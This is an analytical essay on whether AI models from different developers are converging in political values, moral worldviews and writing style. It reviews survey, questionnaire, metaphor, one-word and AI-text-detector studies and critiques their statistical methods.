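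Suppose a researcher asks models from five developers whether they favour a wealth tax, then asks the next two generations the same question. The scores are invented, and each is the percentage of answers in favour.

| Generation | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 42 | 50 | 58 | 70 | 50 | 15.2 |
| Second | 44 | 47 | 50 | 53 | 56 | 50 | 4.7 |
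| Third | 64 | 67 | 70 | 73 | 76 | 70 | 4.7 |

The standard deviation falls by more than two-thirds between the first two generations, which suggests convergence, but with five scores in each generation the drop is only just statistically significant. The usual test divides the larger variance (232) by the smaller (22.5), which gives 10.3. For groups of this size, the ratio has to exceed 9.6 to be significant at the two-sided 5 percent level.

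That test also assumes that the models are independent, but developers train on much of the same text, and some may train on a rival's output. If two of the five models were in effect copies of others, the researcher would have only three independent scores per generation, and the threshold for three is 39. The test also treats the two generations as unrelated, although the same developers appear in both. A paired test would give much stronger evidence of narrowing, because here each developer moved towards the centre by a similar proportion, but pairing doesn't make the developers independent of one another.

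Sampling noise can also make models appear to converge. If each score is based on 20 answers, its standard error near 50 percent is about 11 points, so the scores of five models with identical views would typically have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 400 answers each, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 points. A researcher who collected 20 answers per model in the first year and 400 in the second would therefore record convergence even if no model had changed.

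In the third generation every developer's score rises by 20 points, so the models stay converged although none of the values has persisted.

### The Economist's map of 25 models

In the widest recent comparison, The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models in June 2026. Researchers use the survey to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and personal freedom. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

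According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), every model fell in the self-expression half except Talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went beyond Sweden, the country furthest in that direction. On the other axis, the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, according to Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*. Talkie rates God as extremely important, but even it was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa, whose values none of the models reflected.

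These results show that the models lean the same way, but comparing them with countries makes the lean look more extreme than it is. A country's position is an average of many people's positions, and most individuals are further from the middle than that average. A model beyond the Swedish average may still hold views that many Swedes hold. Researchers would have to compare the model with individual respondents to find out how unusual it is.

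The map also shows large differences between models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are close together, while DeepSeek R1 and its successor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, are far apart on the secular axis. Two models from one company can therefore differ more than two from rival companies in different countries.

*More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports that The Economist also gave AI models questions from a regular poll of American voters. Most models leaned left. All except DeepSeek V3.2 favoured affirmative action for women and minorities. Grok models were nearer the centre on economics but as socially liberal as the rest.

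The models disagreed on some questions. Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. ChatGPT generally agreed that schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Grok objected, and Claude set out both sides without choosing one. But all the models in that comparison supported same-sex marriage. How much agreement a researcher finds can therefore depend on which questions they ask.

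The same contrast appears in two other press reports from the summer of 2026. Antipov's *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (2026) reports that 16 leading models took one political test dozens of times, and 15 stayed in the same left-wing region whatever the order or wording of the questions. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă* reports that The Washington Post found differences between companies. OpenAI's models came closest to the Democratic Party's positions, while Claude and Gemini more often presented several perspectives. This difference between companies may mostly be in how willing their models are to take a side.

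### In the same quadrant, far apart

The best published figures for comparing models' political positions come from Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave 26 models available in late 2025 three political questionnaires, the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 averaged in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception was Cohere's Command R, which was economically left but slightly authoritarian. Including seven more models from a test of prompt wording brought the count in that quadrant to 31 of 33.

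The models are spread widely within that quadrant, as the average scores for seven of them show. Negative scores mean left on the economic scales and libertarian on the other two.

| Model | Compass, economic | Compass, social | Sapply, economic | Sapply, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | −3.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | −2.0 | +1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
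| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −4.1 | −3.0 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −4.1 | −4.1 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | +1.5 | −4.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both scored as libertarian left on the Compass, but they were 6.4 points apart on a map that runs from −10 to 10 on each axis. On SapplyValues, their economic scores were on opposite sides of the centre, and Grok 4 was the only one of the 26 models to score on the right.

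The "libertarian" part of the shared position depends even more on the questionnaire. GPT-5 looks strongly libertarian on the Compass but mildly authoritarian on SapplyValues. Across the models, the Compass's social axis correlated strongly with SapplyValues' scale of cultural progressivism (0.72) but almost not at all with its authority scale (0.03). So the models mostly share progressive views on culture, which the Compass labels libertarian, rather than a marked dislike of authority.

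The differences between models are also reliable. When seven models answered under ten different wordings of the instructions, differences between models accounted for 90 to 98 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the scale, and wording accounted for less than 2 percent. These results are much more stable than those Röttger and colleagues got from older models, though all ten wordings used the same rigid prompt format, which required a coded answer and allowed no explanation. Sakhawat and colleagues have good evidence for both a common lean and lasting differences between models.

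Scores still depend on how researchers collect the answers. A separate comparison used the probability of each answer option instead of the model's written answer. With that method, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored −1.0 on the economic axis and −1.3 on the social axis, compared with −3.7 and −3.9 in the main study. The shift on each axis is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick.

Models with the same questionnaire score may still behave differently. All 26 models also rated the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and their questionnaire positions did not significantly predict their errors on this task.

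### Grok as the exception

Questionnaires might exaggerate agreement if developers have trained their models to answer them cautiously. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) instead had eight models role-play 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work. Each scenario puts increasing pressure on the model to take a stand over four stages. The third stage adds a deadline, and at the end the model is asked what it gave up. Three judge models rated the replies on ten traits, five typical of liberals and five of conservatives, and combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

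Seven of the models (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Llama and two versions of Qwen) averaged between 24.8 and 38.6. Grok averaged −7.8. Its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average wasn't statistically different from zero. (The paper also gives Grok's score as −22.7 in one passage, but the significance test uses −7.8.)

However, when Khetan and Khetan had the judges score a deliberately balanced reply, it averaged 15.5, so zero is not the neutral point on this scale. Relative to the balanced reply, Claude leans 9 points left, Llama 23 points left and Grok 23 points right. Grok's average is more than three standard errors from the balanced reply, so its lean is significant by that standard, but it is no larger than Llama's. The balanced reply is a single example, and a different one could have scored higher or lower, but the result shows that a model's measured lean depends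 heavily on which score is treated as neutral.

Whether the models look similar can also depend on whether one unusual developer is included. The standard deviation of the eight averages is 14.4 with Grok and 5.7 without it. That drop is nearly as large as the one between the first two generations in the invented example. If a researcher tested Grok one year and left it out the next, the models would seem to have converged even if none of them had changed.

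The number of models in a panel can also mislead. Of Sakhawat and colleagues' 26 models, 15 came from OpenAI, Meta or Google, including eight from OpenAI. Models from the same company are likely to resemble each other, so "25 out of 26" represents far fewer than 26 independent results. A fairer summary would give each developer equal weight, or weight each model by how many people use it, though weighting by users would measure something different.

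### Darker than people, on average

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, compared models with the distribution of individual people's scores rather than national averages. They used an inventory of 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (animate and purposeful). These opinions aren't moral judgments, but they may influence moral advice. For example, a model that thinks people are mostly dangerous might be slower to recommend forgiving someone.

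Eight models each took the inventory ten times: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Their average was below that of 5,171 people on all four scales. The gap was largest for "alive" and smallest for "enticing", and the models differed from one another less than people do. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, scoring close to the human average on three scales. The people in the comparison group chose to take part and were mostly American and English-speaking, so the models may not score lower than people in general.

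The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B to see where the gap arises. The base model scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it for "enticing". The post-trained model scored significantly lower on the first three, close to the other eight models, and about the same as the base model on "enticing". Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in many kinds of requests may come to describe the world as less safe. If many developers do similar safety training, they could unintentionally push their models in the same direction.

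The base model's scores may look normal because its answers were partly random. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 5 average 2.5, which is less than one standard deviation below the human averages for "safe" (2.88) and "alive" (3.01). On "enticing" (human average 3.83), random answers would fall more than one standard deviation below the human average, and this is the scale on which the base model also fell short. Its answers varied more from run to run than the post-trained model's, so some of its apparent optimism may be noise. The study also has only one pair of base and post-trained models.

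Evidence from other pairs is mixed. PoliticsBench gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen nearly the same score, 25.7 and 26.1, which would suggest the political lean was there before post-training. But Sakhawat and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was 3.75 points further left on the Compass's economic axis after post-training than before.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues' other questionnaire shows how the method of counting can affect the measured level of agreement. It has 42 questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and society, with 119 possible positions between them. The models were unanimous on 53 positions, nearly half, meaning that either every model chose the position in every run or none ever did. But these positions aren't separate pieces of evidence. A question offers about three on average, and if all the models give the same answer to a question with three positions,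 they count as unanimous on all three, because they also all reject the other two. The 53 positions could come from fewer than 20 questions.

A better measure is how often two runs answer a question differently. Two runs of the same model differed on 13 percent of the questions, and runs of two different models differed on 22 percent. Variation between runs of the same model therefore accounts for more than half of the disagreement between models. The remaining 9 percentage points are real differences, concentrated in a few subjects such as whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge.

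Lopez-Sola and colleagues also warn that their eight models are not independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent models would be. This concern is separate from whether the shared answer is a good one.

### Chinese models with American answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' values differ by their developer's country, using ten American and ten Chinese models. The American models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5. Both groups also included older models. The models took a 36-item moral questionnaire and answered 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified.

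The researchers rescaled each set of answers to remove any general tendency to give high or low ratings. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's answers and each person's, which is 1 if the two have the same priorities and −1 if they have opposite ones. All 20 models' answers were more similar to Americans' than to Chinese people's. On the survey questions, the gap in similarity was about 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. That part of the analysis excludes five models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, because they refused to answer some of the questions.

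The gap came from a few topics. On the moral questionnaire, the models and the Americans put far more weight than the Chinese respondents on care, which means avoiding harm to others. On the survey, they were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex and less accepting of corporal punishment. A test with other moral questions might have shown a smaller gap or none.

The human samples also account for some of the models' measured tilt towards Americans, so the raw figures overstate it. On the moral questionnaire, even the average answers of the Chinese participants were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This could happen if the Chinese participants differed more among themselves, because any single set of answers would then match them less well. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models tilted towards Americans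 much more strongly than the Chinese average did, so the samples don't explain all of the tilt.

The same study tested whether the models could answer as people from different cultures would. A model told that it was a Chinese national, for example, should have answered more like Chinese people do. On the survey questions, assigning a model the same nationality as the people it was compared with raised similarity by only about 0.04, and asking the questions in those people's language had about the same effect. The models thus reproduced little of the moral difference between the two countries. Haslett and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2024, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also gave highly consistent moral answers whatever persona the researchers assigned.

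Two other results suggest that a model's country of origin has some effect. In the worldviews study, the only models that endorsed collectivism were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese. *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (Герцен, 2026) describes a Russian study in which the domestic models GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduced the Russian context more accurately than foreign ones. The study also found that the language of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. The Economist asked its survey questions in English, and the answers might have varied more if it had questioned each model in the main language of that model's home market.

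### Do more capable models agree more?

The best-known claim of convergence comes from Mantas Mazeika and co-authors in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose repeatedly between pairs of described outcomes, and calculated from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more similar preferences. They called this utility convergence.

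The comparison is by capability rather than release date. Newer models are usually more capable, so the result is weak evidence of a trend over time, but a small model released in 2025 may be weaker than a large one from 2023.

A simpler explanation is that weak models choose less consistently, which Mazeika and his co-authors also found. Inconsistent choices lower the correlation between two models even if their underlying preferences never change. If a model's reliability *R* is the correlation between two of its own runs, then

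$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Suppose the true correlation between two models' preferences is 0.8. If both models have a reliability of 0.4, a researcher will observe a correlation of 0.32. If their reliability rises to 0.9, the researcher will observe 0.72. The observed correlation has more than doubled, but only because the models have become more consistent. Dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities would show how much convergence remained after accounting for this change in consistency.

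Other critics object to how researchers elicit such preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' answers on cultural values were highly unstable across question formats. A forced choice makes this worse, because a model that is indifferent between two outcomes still has to pick one. If capable models break ties in the same way, for example by choosing the first option, they will seem to share a preference.

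The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika is a researcher, puts more emphasis on differences in its newer *AI Values Dashboard*. The dashboard ranks people, companies and countries using thousands of forced choices by models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It reports "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed." These models are far more capable than the ones in the 2025 paper, so greater capability has evidently not made models agree about everything. But the two projects measure different preferences, and models could agree that saving lives matters more than saving money while disagreeing about which company deserves to prosper.

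### Whether anyone has shown convergence over time

None of these studies shows that the values of models from different developers are converging. The Economist's survey, the worldviews study, PoliticsBench and the comparison of Chinese and American models each cover one set of models at one point in time. Sakhawat and colleagues leave tracking successive generations to future research, and say developers could be moving towards a common position or away from one.

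*Changing Tunes* comes closest to the right design, with 36 weeks of answers from three developers' models. The models drifted rightward, some more than others, but that doesn't show whether the gaps between them grew or shrank. In Vasilyev's daily series, Mistral's move towards the other chatbots was a single jump, not a trend.

In a study of chatbots as they were in February 2025, Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek put more stress on following rules, while others favoured independence of thought and action. One of the researchers cautions in Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots* that the team hasn't repeated the study with newer models. Asking newer models the same questions would show whether the two groups still differ.

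Sakhawat and colleagues' scores already allow a rough check. All 26 models answered the same questions under the same conditions, and OpenAI and Meta are the only developers with successive generations of one model line among them. The table shows the straight-line distance between the two companies' models on each questionnaire. The questionnaires use different scales (those of 8Values run from 0 to 100), so the distances are comparable only within a row.

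| Questionnaire | GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B (spring 2024) | GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| SapplyValues | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 8Values | 12.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

On all three questionnaires, OpenAI's and Meta's models were further apart in 2025 than in 2024. Most of the change on the Compass came from OpenAI's models, which moved left and in a libertarian direction while Meta's hardly moved. The comparison covers only two developers over little more than a year, and others may have drawn closer. But it used the same questionnaires at both dates, so it is some evidence against convergence.

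## Whether models share a style, and whether it lasts

Models that disagree about a wealth tax may still write alike. A style is a set of repeated choices, such as preferring one word to its synonyms, reusing a favourite image, or writing a bulleted list where another writer would use a paragraph. These choices are not moral judgments, but they can become norms. If most of the cover letters and condolence notes people read open the same way and use the same few images, readers may come to treat that as the correct way to write, and a teacher or an editor may mark down anything else.

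Readers' taste may also be part of the cause. A researcher interviewed by Science Friday described online studies in which people slightly preferred scientific abstracts containing words such as "showcase" and "underscore". If the people who rate models' answers share that preference, post-training will make models use those words more often.

### Words, meanings and ideas

The simplest measure is word frequency. A researcher counts how often each word appears in two models' texts and compares the counts, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common. This measure does not capture meaning. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" express a similar idea but share only the word "a".

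Embeddings capture such paraphrases. Cen and colleagues used these lists of numbers to represent the meaning of answers. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and researchers compare them by cosine similarity, which here runs from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. But a single score doesn't identify what the texts have in common. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *The Lock-in Hypothesis*) had people rate 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of shared meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with ratings of shared form, such as layout and length.

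A researcher who can sort the answers by idea can also calculate the effective number of ideas. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers that use idea *i*, this is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

Ten equally common ideas give an effective number of 10. Suppose 80 percent of answers compare time to a river, 10 percent to a thief and 10 percent to a weaver. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and its exponential, the effective number, is about 1.9. The pool contains three ideas but has slightly less variety than an even split between two. A pool with only two ideas, split 65 to 35, also has an effective number of about 1.9, so the share of the most common idea is worth reporting too.

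### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models write alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and chose 100 for testing. One was to write a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness. The main results cover 25 of these models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models.

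When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of the combinations of model and request. Different models also gave similar answers, with average cosine similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model were at the top of that range. Some answers shared exact wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

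In the paper's main example, 25 models each wrote 50 answers to "Write a metaphor about time". On a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, the 1,250 answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that, on average, they came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model.

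### What similarity to expect anyway

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null baseline, the similarity expected without convergence. Jiang and colleagues used answers to randomly paired questions as their reference, and these all scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That baseline is very easy to beat, because two people's answers to the same question share a topic, a language and probably a rough length even if the people haven't converged.

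Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, set a harder standard. They took answers by 43 of the original study's models and looked for pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. To find these pairs, they used a program to group the answers to 50 questions by their embeddings. For 15 questions, they had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and label each with its main idea.

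| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (embedding groups) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same question, any ideas (original paper) | not reported | 61% |

Two answers can therefore pass the 0.8 threshold even when their ideas differ. But the original paper's pairs passed it roughly two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the stricter baseline reduces the effect without removing it.

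The remaining effect is better evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different companies' models resemble each other. The 61 percent comes from the original paper's test of repeated answers by the same model, under a sampling method meant to add variety. The averages between models range from 0.71, about the level for answers with different ideas, to 0.82, about 0.1 above that level. The two studies' models and questions don't match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves a much smaller gap than the one between 0.15 and 0.8.

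The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, whereas 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22. Eight is therefore closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the claim that the time metaphors form two clusters. They collected 750 new answers from 15 models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had Claude Fable 5 label the metaphors in each answer, which could contain several. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. In the original team's answers from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. The answers therefore had one dominant image and many less common ones, so they were, if anything, more concentrated on a single image than two clusters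 would be.

The effective number of images depends heavily on whether we include answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. It was 6.2 across all 750 answers, 132 of which offered such a choice, but 1.9 among the 617 that committed to one metaphor. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so these results shouldn't be generalized to the others.

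Neither team has a matched human comparison. The river is an ancient image for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but abandoned it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more careful about both points. It describes the randomly paired answers as a guide to the scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence", and the two groups of metaphors as visually prominent regions of a two-dimensional map. The measured similarities are still valid, but the gap between them and the similarity of the random pairs doesn't show how much answers to the same prompt converge.

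### The word that models pick

Human comparisons are easier when the answer is a single word. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models answered each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. A program counted exact matches, so the results don't depend on embeddings or a judge model.

The models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time when asked to pick any word. In an earlier round, 27 of 44 models gave it at least once in four tries. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. Models that didn't give the most common answer tended to give the same second choice. When they didn't name Edison as an inventor, for example, they named Tesla 95 percent of the time.

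For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first examples given by American undergraduates, who had listed them for psychologists around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. Oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers for trees and 31 percent of the students'. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14 percent of students but made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

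In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 for students. The metaphor studies lack a human baseline like this one, but the comparison is imperfect because the students made lists while each model gave one word, and the selection of categories favours those with an obvious best example. A broader human population would probably have given more varied answers than the students did. The models weren't narrower in every category. Two-thirds of the students named the United States as a country, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

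The default also depends on the language. Parikh asked models for a word in 44 languages, and "serendipity" was the most common answer only in English. The models settled on "sky" in Persian, Malay and seven Indic languages, "sun" in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. Answers within a language vary little, but they aren't translations of one word.

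Models often give the same answers even when asked for something unusual. When 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result with metaphors. Their best rewordings of the prompt, one of which told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, reduced the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant.

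Some of the sameness exists before post-training. In Parikh's tests of four open training pipelines, the base models ranked the field's most common answer above its main alternatives in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Training on example answers, usually the first step of post-training, then made the models much more likely to give that answer. But "serendipity" appeared only later. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 tries. After training on example answers, the model gave it 14 percent of the time, and after two further steps only 2 percent.

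### Whether styles are converging

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the embedding distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different providers' models released around the same time. When the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the *Artificial Hivemind* requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance fell in all 1,000 reruns that varied which model represented each provider.

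Qiu and colleagues compared models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five open-weight families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), using 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and tone. They report that models became "more like themselves but not more like one another." The distance between repeated answers by one model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while the distance between different models' answers rose on 14 of 21.

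The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Qiu and colleagues also found models moving closer together on whole-text embeddings, the only measure that Patel and colleagues used. And a fall in that measure doesn't have to mean that the models' typical answers are moving closer. If every embedding has length 1, the average distance between answers by models A and B is

$$D_{AB}=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AA}+D_{BB})$$

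where *μ* is a model's average embedding, and *D<sub>AA</sub>* and *D<sub>BB</sub>* are the average distances between two answers by the same model. Suppose that both models' own answers are 0.20 apart in the old generation and 0.10 apart in the new one, while the distance between the models falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Subtracting the first figure from the second leaves 0.10 in both generations. The models have become more repetitive, and their average answers are exactly as far apart as before.

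Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model to each prompt, so their data can't separate the two parts. Qiu and colleagues found that models do repeat themselves more, which could explain at least some of the fall. This repetition would do some harm, because a person who asks two chatbots for ideas would get less variety than before. But it is a different process from companies copying one another, and reversing it would require different measures.

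Parikh's census also found mixed results. He scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2. Among models of the same size class, later releases were more conventional in the GPT, Gemini Flash and Grok lines and among Qwen's largest models. Claude's answers became more conventional over nine releases, but the trend then partly reversed. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored between 1.7 and 2.0 bits, while Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.2 and 1.4. The major lines taken together showed no significant trend.

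Reasoning may account for part of the rise in conformity. Of 25 models that could run with reasoning on or off, 22 gave more conventional answers at their default setting than with reasoning off. A switch to reasoning by default can therefore distort this comparison between generations too.

A developer can also reverse the trend quickly. DeepSeek's v3-0324 scored 1.6 bits, while v3.2, which DeepSeek made by training an existing model further, scored 3.2 bits, among the most unusual in the panel. The next generation scored below 2 again. Much of v3.2's originality came from a wider range of answers rather than different favourites, but it shows that building on a particular base model doesn't make sameness inevitable.

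### Whether the marks of AI text survive a new release

The one-word defaults barely change while the models stay the same. Parikh reran 41 models after about three months, and the new answers differed from the old ones barely more than two random halves of the same data differed from each other. The favourite changed in only 2 of 31 categories (the gemstone went from sapphire to diamond and the insect from ant to butterfly). Real changes in style are more likely to come with new versions.

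AI-text detectors can measure those changes. If a detector trained on a company's old models also recognises the new one, the features it relies on have persisted. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They set each detector to flag 1 percent of human abstracts by mistake. They also converted dashes and curly quotation marks to plain characters beforehand, so the detectors could not rely on the em dash, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

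| Detector trained on | Tested on | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5.1 | 85.5% |
| Earlier Meta versions | Llama 4 | 99.2% |
| Earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3.8 | 86% |

The marks usually carried over from one version to the next. For 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor in the study, detectors trained on the company's earlier versions caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites. The two exceptions were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, Meta's first open-weight model after the Llama line. Their vocabulary also differed most from that of their nearest predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the greater the difference in vocabulary, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85).

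So style persisted for long runs and then changed suddenly, and the runs were longer at some companies than at others. A researcher would conclude that AI style is very stable from studying only Alibaba's models, but would conclude the opposite from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4.

A detector trained on one version of a model may fail on the next even if their writing is similar, because it learns whatever best separates its training examples from human writing and may ignore the features the versions share. It may also fail because the new version writes more like a person. Nakajima and Mizuno's test of a commercial detector, Pangram, helps to distinguish these cases. Pangram missed only 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites, so GPT-5's writing still had plenty of recognisable features, but they differed from those of OpenAI's earlier models. Pangram missed 80 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites,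 but a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone caught 97 percent, so that model's writing also had regular features, which detectors built for other models tended to miss.

The study covers English abstracts from one journal and leaves out Claude and Gemini. The style of a line of models could change abruptly in scientific prose but stay the same in other kinds of writing, such as condolence notes.

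### Tracing a text to its model

Qiu and colleagues' comparison of 18 models shows which features still distinguish one model's writing from another's. A larger distance means that two answers to the same prompt differ more.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 1.7 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 5.1 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 4.8 |
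| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 3.0 |

The way an answer begins, ends and uses headers is a far better clue to its source than its meaning is. But a user can delete these features in a few seconds, so they may help trace an unedited chatbot answer but not an edited essay.

Models from the same family also tend to make similar unusual word choices. When each model in the census was matched to the one with the most similar unusual answers, the two came from the same family in 56 of 93 cases. Parikh calculated that about 43 such matches would be expected from how often the models give common or rare answers in general, so only the excess of about 13 suggests a family resemblance. He could not reliably link individual pairs of models.

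Models from different companies also differ in style. In Parikh's study of how models respond to pressure from a user, six of the 17 behaviours he coded varied by company in a way that release date didn't explain. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and suggest an alternative. Google's models referred to their own nature or rules about three times as often as the average. OpenAI's models warned and named feelings less often. This is some evidence that a company's style lasts across releases, but none of these studies tested whether a single unlabelled text can be traced to the model that wrote it.

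### Alike now, different later

In Nakajima and Mizuno's data, texts resembled others from the same period more than others from the same company. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5 percent of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of about the same age. The detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. Comparing the two companies' models in late 2024 would have shown that they wrote alike, but not that their shared style would change.

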